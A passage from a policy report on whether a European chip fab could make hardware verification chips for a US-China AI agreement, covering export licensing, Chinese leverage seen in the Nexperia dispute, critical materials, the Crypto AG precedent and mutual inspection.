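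An EU-wide authorisation for verification chips would give Beijing more certainty than a German licence, but it would probably need a new law from the Parliament and the Council, which could take a year or more. The Commission can add China to the existing authorisation for encryption products more quickly. However, every exporter of those products could then use it to ship them to China, and member states would surely object.

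If the United States and China chose a German fab, they should therefore ask for:

- a long project licence from BAFA, with notice before any suspension
- written consent from Portugal or any other country where the chips are packaged or tested
- a German decision on which data inspectors may read, copy and send home
- a joint statement by the member states that monitoring Chinese military clusters does not breach the 1989 embargo
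- a promise from the Commission to consult both governments before a priority order delays the chips.

The joint statement could be the hardest to obtain, because any of the 27 EU governments can normally block a foreign policy decision. The parties could start with civilian data centres, for which Germany could grant the licence without asking the other governments to reinterpret the embargo.

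## What pressure could China put on a European host?

China could not easily stop a European fab from making verification chips, because the fab's machines and design software come mostly from elsewhere. But China could cost the fab's owner a lot of money. Infineon earns more than a third of its revenue in Greater China, and Beijing controls exports of several materials that chipmakers use. China's dispute with the Netherlands over Nexperia is the best evidence of how it might use this power. In that dispute, China blocked exports within days and disrupted car production on other continents.

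### How the Nexperia dispute began

Nexperia makes basic components such as transistors, many of them for cars. Its headquarters are in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and its largest factory is in Hamburg, but much of its assembly takes place in China. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia in 2018, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

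In 2023 Nexperia's European managers began planning to make the company less dependent on China, with the Dutch economics ministry's support. They wanted an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang Xuezheng, who ran Nexperia and controlled Wingtech, rejected the plans. He dismissed several managers and told Nexperia to buy $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, about three times as many as it needed.

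American pressure made the conflict more urgent. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). In June 2025 US officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia could lose access to the American market and said its chief executive would almost certainly have to leave. At the end of September the affiliates rule extended the US restrictions to Nexperia.

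The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened at Nexperia on 30 September under a 1952 law that no government had used. His order barred the company for a year from moving operations, dismissing executives or making major strategic decisions without government approval, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025). Karremans told parliament that no other country had pressured him. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he intervened because the chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

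Some of Nexperia's board members went to court the next day. The Enterprise Chamber, a commercial court in Amsterdam, immediately suspended Zhang Xuezheng, appointed an independent director and put the shares under temporary administration, according to the law firm CMS. The government says it had no part in that case.

### How China retaliated

China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. Nexperia's European fabs sent wafers to a plant in Dongguan for packaging, so the ban also cut off chips made from European wafers. Each chip is cheap, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without it, and approving a substitute takes time.

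The chip shortage forced Honda to stop or reduce production at several overseas plants. Honda put the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (Adnkronos, 2025). Its chief financial officer said the shortage would reduce North American deliveries by 110,000 vehicles, according to WardsAuto. *China eases export ban on Nexperia chips* (Schaal, 2025) reports that Europe also had disruptions, but not the large-scale collapse industry groups had feared.

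China's ban caused only part of the shortage. Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October, according to a report in the state-run China Daily (Ma, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). Nexperia had accused its Chinese units of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a trade truce. On 9 November China exempted Nexperia chips for civilian use from its ban, according to The Star's *China grants exemptions to export curbs on Nexperia chips for civilian use* (2025). Beijing also demanded that the EU press the Netherlands to reverse its actions. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called China's measures "a show of goodwill".

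### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Wingtech has not regained control of Nexperia, because the Dutch court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang Xuezheng suspended. Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority.

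The company has in effect split in two. Nexperia China says it was operating fully independently by May 2026 and now uses almost entirely Chinese production. It has also begun making chips on 12-inch wafers, which Nexperia's European fabs cannot do. These are Nexperia China's own claims, but they fit the Dutch side's complaint that it has lost control of the Chinese units.

Dutch and Chinese courts are now issuing conflicting orders. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million), until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). No settlement can divide these shares unless the court lifts the freeze. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech faces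 fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China.

Each side also wants compensation. Wingtech is suing for 8 billion yuan, and Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after losing the Chinese units, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue is recovering, and rose 9.3% from the previous quarter to $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is still about 25% below its quarterly average for 2025.

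### What the case means for a verification fab

China can retaliate much faster than a fab can adapt. It took four days to block Nexperia's exports and another five weeks to exempt civilian chips. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a Dresden fab, so if China stopped packaged verification chips from leaving its territory, the parties could not quickly make replacements.

They could avoid that problem by keeping every production step out of China. Chips made in Dresden and packaged near Porto would reach American inspectors without passing through Chinese customs. The contract should name the packaging site, since large packaging companies also have plants in China and might otherwise move the work there.

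Companies that had no part in the dispute bore most of the cost. Honda's estimated loss was many times the amount, about $12 million, that a fab might earn from wafers for ten million small verification chips. The German government would therefore have to consider German carmakers, which build and sell many cars in China, even if the host fab had no Chinese customers.

The case also suggests that pressure works better on some institutions than on others. Karremans suspended his order after 50 days, but the court's measures are still in force more than a year later. A German minister could suspend an export licence during a dispute with China. The agreement would be harder to disrupt if some of the host's duties were in contracts or laws that a minister could not set aside alone.

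But it is hard to tell how much China's pressure achieved, because China eased the ban only after a wider deal with the United States. The affiliates rule, which threatened Nexperia, was also part of that deal. The Dutch might have held out longer, or given way sooner, if the United States and China had not been negotiating.

The case also can't show how China would treat a fab that it wanted to keep running. Beijing was punishing a government that had restricted a Chinese-owned company. Under a verification agreement, China would need the fab's chips to monitor American data centres, so blocking production would also weaken its own inspections. It would have most reason to interfere if it had already decided to leave the agreement, or if it thought it could delay the devices to be installed in China without delaying those for the United States. Mixing the chips and allocating them to the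 two countries at random would make it harder to delay only one country's devices.

### How much European chipmakers sell in China

Infineon is heavily exposed to Chinese pressure because about 38% of its revenue comes from Greater China. Infineon's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists revenue of €14.662 billion for the financial year that ended in September 2025, and the data site Stock Analysis' *Infineon Technologies AG (FRA:IFX)* lists €5.58 billion of that as coming from Greater China.

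Infineon's Greater China revenue probably overstates what Beijing could threaten, because it includes Taiwan, over which Beijing has no direct control. In 2024, mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for €4.06 billion of the region's €5.13 billion in revenue, according to Stock Analysis' *Infineon Technologies AG (ETR:IFX)*. If that proportion held in 2025, they provided about €4.4 billion, or 30% of Infineon's total revenue.

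The other companies' figures are not directly comparable because the companies assign sales to countries in different ways. For example, an American designer might have a European fab's chips delivered to a phone factory in Shenzhen. A fab that counts sales by delivery address would record a sale to China, while one that counts by the customer's headquarters would record a sale to the United States.

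- NXP counts by delivery address, and in recent years it has reported roughly a third of its revenue, or slightly more, from China and Hong Kong. Some of those chips leave China again inside finished products.
- GlobalFoundries groups its customers by headquarters. Its largest customers are American, so its Chinese share is probably far below Infineon's, although many of its chips end up in Chinese factories.
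- STMicroelectronics' headline results show sales for Asia Pacific as a whole, which overstates its dependence on China.
- X-FAB's main customer, Melexis, sells many of its car sensors in Asia. A boycott of Melexis in China would hurt X-FAB even though X-FAB's own sales to Melexis are European.

ESMC has no sales yet, but Beijing could try to influence it by threatening the Chinese business of its owners, especially TSMC.

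### How sales become leverage

China can punish a foreign chipmaker without banning its products completely. In 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory company, after a security review. It can also delay mergers. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP in 2018 because Chinese regulators had not approved it. A company that wanted to buy a rival might therefore avoid angering Beijing even if it sold little in China.

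Infineon could lose far more revenue in China than it would earn from verification chips. A 1% chance of losing a year of Greater China sales is an expected loss of about €56 million in revenue. Even Infineon's whole security-chip division, Connected Secure Systems, had revenue of €1.42 billion in 2025, about a quarter of the company's sales in Greater China. Infineon's managers would want assurances from Beijing before taking an order for verification chips, much as GlobalFoundries' managers would want them from Washington.

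China's share of Infineon's revenue could fall as other markets grow. Infineon (2026) expects revenue of about €20 billion in the 2027 financial year, up from €16.353 billion, with nearly €4 billion from power supplies for data centres. But some of those data centres may be Chinese, so the effect on Beijing's leverage is uncertain.

IHP, by contrast, is publicly funded, so it has no large Chinese business to lose and no reason to seek Beijing's approval for a merger. China could end research cooperation or refuse visas to its scientists, but neither would stop the pilot line. To put serious pressure on IHP, Beijing would have to threaten Germany as a whole, for example by restricting sales of German cars in China.

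### Do factories in China make a company more acceptable?

Several European producers have moved some manufacturing to China to keep their Chinese customers. These arrangements differ in what the foreign company puts at risk:

| Company | Arrangement in China | What China could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics | Joint venture with Sanan in Chongqing for silicon carbide power chips; Hua Hong makes some of its 40 nm microcontrollers | Its investment, its technology and local supply |
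| Infineon | Its own packaging plant in Wuxi, and Chinese foundries for some products | The plant, its staff and supplies to Chinese customers |
| GlobalFoundries | A 2025 agreement with a Chinese foundry to make chips for customers in China | Payments and the use of licensed technology |

STMicroelectronics probably has the most to lose, because its joint venture with Sanan was planned as a $3.2 billion project and Sanan holds 51% of it. GlobalFoundries seems less exposed, since its partner owns the factory. In 2017 it agreed to a more ambitious plan to build a fab in Chengdu, but it abandoned the site before starting production.

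Through local production, Chinese officials could get to know these companies' managers, and Chinese engineers who had worked with GlobalFoundries' technology might find its production records easier to understand. But the chips in these projects are for cars and industry, and the deals don't give Chinese inspectors access to a fab in Dresden or Crolles.

Such deals also create assets that a Chinese court can freeze. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters still legally owns the five subsidiaries, but it cannot sell or restructure them and says it has no control over them. STMicroelectronics and Infineon would have to consider the risk of a similar freeze in any serious dispute. Using a partner's factory, as GlobalFoundries does, limits the potential financial loss but gives the partner knowledge it could use to compete.

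Washington might accept a partnership to make ordinary car chips but still worry if the Chinese partner used the same process as the one for the verification chips. The partner's engineers would then know where a change to those chips was hardest to detect. The parties could choose a process that the European company had not licensed in China. They could also ask the company for a list of the technical files it had already shared there.

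### Which materials China controls

China has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it generally banned shipments of both to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The licence requirement remains. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes also remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

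In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven of the rare earths, a group of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. It added much broader rules in October but has suspended them until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The list of suspended notices in O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) includes only those from October, so the April licence requirement still applies.

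One of the suspended notices would require foreign companies to ask Beijing before re-exporting some products made with Chinese materials. It probably wouldn't cover a verification chip, which contains almost no rare earths. Under the same notice, China would decide case by case whether to supply rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm and below. If the rules returned, that could affect ESMC's 12 nm line, but not a 22 nm or 130 nm process.

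Chipmakers rarely publish what they buy, so this table infers each fab's needs from its processes:

| Material | Use in a fab | Who depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium | Thin silicon-germanium layers that speed up transistors | IHP most clearly; also GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, ESMC's planned processes and some lines at STMicroelectronics |
| Gallium | Gallium nitride and gallium arsenide chips for power and radio equipment | Other products from Infineon, X-FAB and STMicroelectronics, but not ordinary silicon verification chips |
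| Rare earths | Protective coatings in etching machines, polishing materials, and magnets in motors and pumps | All the fabs, mainly through equipment and parts suppliers |

China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It was also the leading producer and exporter of germanium metal. Western governments are funding alternative sources, but according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), none was likely to reach a large scale within a year.

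However, IHP would need very little germanium. Suppose each 200 mm wafer has a silicon-germanium layer 30 nm thick, and a quarter of the atoms in it are germanium. Even if the layer covered the whole wafer, it would contain only about 1.4 milligrams of germanium. The 13,800 wafers calculated earlier for ten million IHP chips would contain about 19 grams. Even if the process wasted 99% of the germanium, the whole order would need only about 2 kilograms.

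The parties could easily buy that much in advance. Fabs use germanium as a gas called germane, which is toxic and flammable, so it might be safer to store the metal and have a supplier convert it when needed. The supplier should be outside China, and preferably outside the United States in case the American ban returns. A root of trust that used only IHP's ordinary transistors might need no germanium.

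Rare earths are harder to stockpile because the fab mostly buys them inside replacement parts. An etching machine may need a newly coated component every few months, and a shortage at the coating company could stop the machine. Such a shortage would also affect chipmakers in Asia, including some that supply China, so Beijing would struggle to aim it at one European fab. China could be more precise by refusing licences in a way directed at a named company. GlobalFoundries' defence work in Dresden might give China a reason to refuse, since licence applicants must state who will use the material and for what.

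### Would this leverage reassure Beijing or worry Washington?

Beijing might trust Infineon more because the company could lose billions of euros in annual sales, as well as its reputation, if Chinese inspectors found a hardware Trojan in its chips. Its managers would therefore have a strong reason to refuse a request from a European or American intelligence service to alter the chips.

But the threat of losing Chinese sales would matter less to managers if they thought inspections would miss a change to the chips. The intelligence service that requested the change would not lose those sales, and it might bypass the managers by recruiting a few engineers. So China would still need to watch production and test the finished chips, however much pressure it could put on the company.

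Washington could see the same €5.58 billion as a reason to doubt the host. China might ask Infineon to share a confidential design file, delay an American shipment or keep quiet about a suspicious test result. These favours would be easier to grant than inserting a Trojan while American inspectors watched the line, and some might never be discovered. In the Nexperia case, Beijing linked its export ban to a political demand on European governments.

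American access to the fab would reduce this worry but not remove it. The US government could keep its own copies of the design files and production records, test chips in its own laboratory and receive shipments on a fixed schedule. Infineon would then have few ways to help China secretly. Under Chinese pressure, it could still refuse to renew the contract. That refusal would be visible, and if both sides had spare devices, they would have time to find another fab.

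The two kinds of leverage also change over time. Nexperia China's switch to local wafers suggests that Chinese companies can replace at least some European chips. Boycotting European suppliers may therefore come to hurt China less, which would make the threat of a boycott more believable. But each boycott would leave the targeted company with fewer Chinese sales to lose, and so less reason to worry about the next threat.

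Washington has less reason to fear that China could buy or threaten its way into IHP, but Beijing cannot count on commercial self-interest to keep the institute honest and would have to rely almost entirely on inspection. Relying on inspection is more realistic for IHP's small open chips than for a complex processor made at 12 nm.

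## Would Beijing and Washington regard a European host as impartial?

Beijing and Washington probably would not regard a European host as impartial, though they might accept one anyway. Beijing has better grounds for distrust, because Germany belongs to NATO and West German intelligence once secretly co-owned a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines. Washington would worry about Chinese hackers inside European chipmakers and about those chipmakers' sales in China. A right to inspect the hardware's design and production would probably reassure either government more than a different host country would.

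Lawyers can work out who can legally direct a fab from shareholder records and export rules. Trust is harder to settle, because a government's beliefs about what a host would do in secret depend on history and alliances, and a contract can do little to change those beliefs. The most relevant precedent is Crypto AG, whose customers did not know who owned it or what it was selling them.

### How Crypto AG deceived its customers

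Crypto AG sold encryption machines from Switzerland to more than 120 countries. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a secret deal with American intelligence in 1951, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post investigation that drew on the CIA's internal history. Under the deal, he would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved and sell older, weaker ones to the rest.

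The deception went further when Crypto AG moved from gears to electronic circuits. The electronic machines mixed each message with a stream of characters that was meant to look random. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) realised that a circuit could seem to produce an endless stream while repeating itself at short intervals. Code-breakers who knew about the repetition could work out the pattern and read the message. In 1967 the company released the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Such changes sometimes cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments.

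In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their names behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The BND left in 1993, partly because Iran had arrested a Crypto salesman the year before, according to an intelligence expert cited by DW. The CIA stayed until 2018. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

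### Why Swiss neutrality did not protect them

Swiss neutrality helped foreign intelligence services by making Crypto AG look trustworthy. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) concluded in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives such services a reason to use them as cover.

Swiss intelligence also took part. From 1993 it knew that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. Rather than warn the customers, it collected technical details so that it could read their messages too, later with American consent. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it. The committee found that the cooperation had been legal, and that Swiss law still lets a foreign service use a Swiss company this way if it works with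 the Swiss service to spy on other countries.

A similar secret purchase would be harder at Infineon, X-FAB or GlobalFoundries, because listed companies have to disclose their large shareholders. But the NSA designed Crypto AG's H-460 three years before the CIA and BND bought the company, while Hagelin still controlled it. An intelligence service only needs the right people to cooperate, so even accurate ownership records would not prove that a fab is honest.

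The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines. They relied on their own cryptography, as The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020) explains. China could not solve the verification problem by building its own devices, because Washington would not install hardware that only China had made and checked.

### What Beijing could hold against Germany

Germany has hosted American troops for decades and stores American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, has continued to work with the NSA since leaving Crypto AG. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had used search terms supplied by the NSA to monitor communications, including those of European officials and companies. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a service that helped the United States spy on other Europeans would refuse to help it spy on China.

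One of the candidates, Infineon, also has an awkward link to Crypto AG. It was Siemens' chip division until 1999, and the BND had brought in Siemens to advise Crypto AG on business and technical matters in return for 5% of its sales. Nothing suggests that the chip division had any part in the operation, but Beijing could still raise the link in negotiations.

Germany and the United States have different interests, but their disputes over American spying would not reassure China much, because the spying was on allies. The NSA spied on Germany, reportedly including Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and German officials in the Crypto operation objected to American spying on NATO members.

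We have to infer Beijing's view of a European verification fab from this kind of evidence and from how Beijing has treated foreign technology. Chinese officials often urge Europe to show "strategic autonomy", meaning independence from Washington. This suggests that they doubt Europe's independence but think it could increase. Chinese scientists have supported verification in general terms. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and others joined Western colleagues in calling for international funding for research on AI safety and verification. We cannot infer from that support which country they would trust to make the hardware.

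### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China's regulators have already objected to chips that might perform some of a verification chip's functions. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks of its H20, an AI chip sold to Chinese customers, and to submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

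The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature" (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Nvidia's came about two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Beijing may have wanted to pressure Nvidia or encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, but it could also have been worried about security.

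A guarantee processor that can refuse forbidden work has an agreed shutdown function, so it would raise the same fear more strongly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would prevent Washington from stopping a Chinese cluster alone. Beijing might find it easier to start with sensors and processors that only report. Even then, Beijing could make an accusation like the one against Nvidia at a convenient moment, and a manufacturer cannot easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. The agreement should therefore require the accuser to show its evidence to both sides' laboratories.

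### China's rules on cryptography

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, divides cryptography into three classes. Two protect state secrets and are under strict government control. The third, commercial cryptography, covers everything else. Operators of critical infrastructure must protect certain systems with commercial cryptography and get its security assessed. Assessors generally expect China's own algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encrypting data.

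A chip that offered only Western cryptographic algorithms might therefore be unsuitable for some Chinese data centres. Beijing could grant an exemption, but it might prefer algorithms that its own cryptographers had approved. China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms are public, so American engineers could study them, but engineers in each country might still suspect a hidden weakness in the other's standards.

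The chip could use both countries' algorithms. If it signed each record once with SM2 and once with a Western algorithm, using separate keys, a forger would have to break both. The second signature would add little work for a root of trust, which signs only occasional records. A tap could encrypt its data with AES and then again with SM4. SM4 and AES have the same block size, so the 100 GB/s tap described earlier would need 26 cipher engines instead of 13. The two kinds of engine should be similar in size, so the encryption circuits would take up about twice the area.

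### What a Taiwanese-run fab would mean to Beijing

ESMC would be politically awkward because TSMC might need Taipei's consent before admitting Chinese inspectors. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and rejects the authority of its government, so it would not want to sign an agreement that depended on that consent. But ESMC is a German company, so Beijing and Washington could sign the agreement with Germany and leave TSMC to obtain any Taiwanese permits privately.

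Beijing also sees TSMC as increasingly close to the United States. In 2025 its Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taiwan's ruling party of giving the company away to Washington. But China lets TSMC run a fab in Nanjing, so Beijing would accept a Taiwanese operator in at least some settings.

A crisis over Taiwan would be the hardest case, because a blockade or war could cut ESMC off from TSMC's engineers just when the United States and China most needed to check on each other. Chips already in service would keep working, but neither government could count on replacements from ESMC.

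### Why Washington would have doubts

The best-documented American concern is a break-in at NXP, one of ESMC's owners. Chimera, a hacking group with links to China, had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until spring 2020, according to NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*, a summary of an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. The group logged in through employees' accounts, using information from earlier data leaks. NXP said the hackers stole intellectual property but caused no material damage.

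The hackers reportedly stole chip designs, and the full extent of the theft is unknown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. NXP discovered the break-in only after the airline Transavia suffered a similar attack. Seven Taiwanese chip companies were also victims, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*, so a Taiwanese operator would not necessarily make a fab safer.

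Altering a verification chip's design files would be much worse than stealing them, which would matter little if the design were public. There is no evidence that Chimera altered any of NXP's files. But a batch of wafers takes about three months, so the hackers had time to follow at least eight batches in a row. The fab could protect the final mask files from such an intruder by storing them on computers with no outside connection and having both governments compare the files' hashes before each use.

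European companies' sales in China, especially Infineon's, would add to American doubts. The US government might also ask why it should accept lower standards for verification chips than for chips in its own weapons.

### Could a European fab meet US standards for trusted suppliers?

No European fab appears to meet the Pentagon's main standard for trusted chip suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits suppliers to design, make, package and test custom chips for military systems. It checks that they protect the chips at every stage and vet the people who handle them. The highest accreditation involves a US security clearance for the site, which a plant outside the United States cannot normally get. GlobalFoundries holds accreditation for its plants in New York and Vermont, but not for its plant in Dresden.

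Foreign-owned fabs can still qualify. GlobalFoundries' American plants do, although the company's majority owner is in Abu Dhabi, because the US government can require arrangements that keep sensitive work away from foreign owners. But those arrangements depend on American law and inspectors, so a Dresden fab that adopted them would look even less neutral to Beijing.

The standard is meant for American military chips, so verification chips would not automatically fall under it. The Pentagon has been working on an alternative called quantifiable assurance, which relies more on evidence about the chip and its production than on clearing the whole factory. That approach suits a jointly inspected fab much better, because Chinese engineers could examine the same evidence.

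A separate American law could complicate the use of devices that combine chips from different countries. From December 2027, it will prohibit US federal agencies from buying certain electronics that contain chips from SMIC, China's largest foundry. If SMIC made the Chinese processor in a paired device, the US government might need a waiver to buy the device for its own data centres.

### Would a neutral country do better?

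Moving production to Austria, Switzerland or Ireland, which are outside NATO, would solve only part of the problem. Although all three countries are neutral, their fabs differ in ownership and technology.

| Fab | What it could probably make | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| ams OSRAM, near Graz, Austria | Sensor chips and perhaps a simple root of trust | Listed Austrian company |
| Infineon, Villach, Austria | Sensor chips | Listed German company |
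| EM Microelectronic, Marin, Switzerland | Small, low-power chips on older processes | Swatch Group |
| Intel, Leixlip, Ireland | Any of the verification chips, including very fast taps | Listed American company, partly owned by the US government |

Austria seems the best compromise for simple chips. It has been neutral since 1955 and hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, so Vienna has experience with inspectors from rival powers. It also applies EU export rules. But it has a reputation as a base for foreign spies, partly because its criminal law has generally punished spying only when it harmed Austria.

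Switzerland has more freedom from EU rules, including those on priority orders, but Crypto AG, the encryption company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, was Swiss. Ireland's government is neutral, but the American company Intel controls the fab at Leixlip. That plant has the most advanced processes in Europe, so US foundry rules would apply to chips made there. Washington would also have direct influence as an Intel shareholder. Beijing could find an Intel fab in Ireland harder to accept than an Infineon fab in Germany, even though Germany is in NATO.

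### A Chinese-owned fab in Italy

LFoundry, a fab in Avezzano, Italy, shows how Washington might react if the roles were reversed, because it is in a NATO country but has a Chinese owner. Clarke reports in *LFoundry quietly sold to startup Wuxi Xichanweixin* that SMIC sold its majority stake in LFoundry in 2019 to Wuxi Xichanweixin Semiconductor, which also bought out the minority shareholders. In 2026 the Italian newspaper La Verità, in *Pechino vuole governarci con i chip*, named the owner as a Chinese fund called "Sparac", whose relationship to the Wuxi company is unclear.

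The fab could make sensors and probably a simple root of trust. LFoundry's *Bringing ideas to life* lists logic processes at 150 and 110 nm and a monthly capacity of 40,000 wafers of 200 mm. The 3,700 wafers needed for ten million small sensors would be about three days' output at full capacity. But the plant has been running below capacity, and in June 2026 about 1,000 workers were on reduced hours, according to AbruzzoNews24's *LFoundry, segnali rassicuranti dal management, ma ora servono nuove commesse*. New managers have since announced a €100 million investment and hope to return to 2021–22 production levels by 2030, according to Abruzzo Independent's *LFoundry, annunciato investimento da 100 milioni*.

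Washington would almost certainly object to LFoundry as the only supplier, even though its workers are Italian and it is in an allied country. It would argue that the Chinese owner could appoint the managers and learn how to get around the inspections. Beijing could make the same argument about GlobalFoundries' American headquarters, so Washington could not reasonably expect Beijing to trust the company's fab just because it is in Germany.

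GlobalFoundries in Dresden and LFoundry in Avezzano could each make one of the paired processors in a simple device, while the US and Chinese governments monitor both fabs. The processors would come from companies tied to rival blocs, but both plants would be subject to EU law. LFoundry's older processes would limit this arrangement to roots of trust and other slow chips, and the US government would still have to accept a Chinese-owned supplier.

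### Can inspection make suspicion tolerable?

The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem without a neutral factory. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections continued until 2001, with Russia taking over the Soviet role. Neither side had to believe the other was impartial, because its own inspectors could check what left the other's plant. However, a Trojan in a chip is much harder to detect than a missile leaving a plant.

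The Crypto AG case also offers some support for relying on inspection. The Swiss committee believes that the company never supplied weak machines to Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could check the machines' security and even influence their design. Foreign customers had no such access. The committee concluded that such checks are possible only if the supplier develops and makes its products in Switzerland, so the government should not buy encryption from abroad.

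If Washington and Beijing followed that advice literally, they would reject every European fab. The host could instead give both governments the kind of access that Swiss authorities had at home. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe network taps as "mutually vetted" devices. The access would have to begin with the design, because the H-460's weakness was in its design.

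If Germany cited the defence work in Dresden to restrict China's access more than America's, Beijing would have good reason to see the fab as another Western-controlled supplier. Even with equal access, inspection would reassure both governments less about a fast tap made at 12 nm than about sensors and roots of trust. For the tap, they would have to rely more on the people running the fab.
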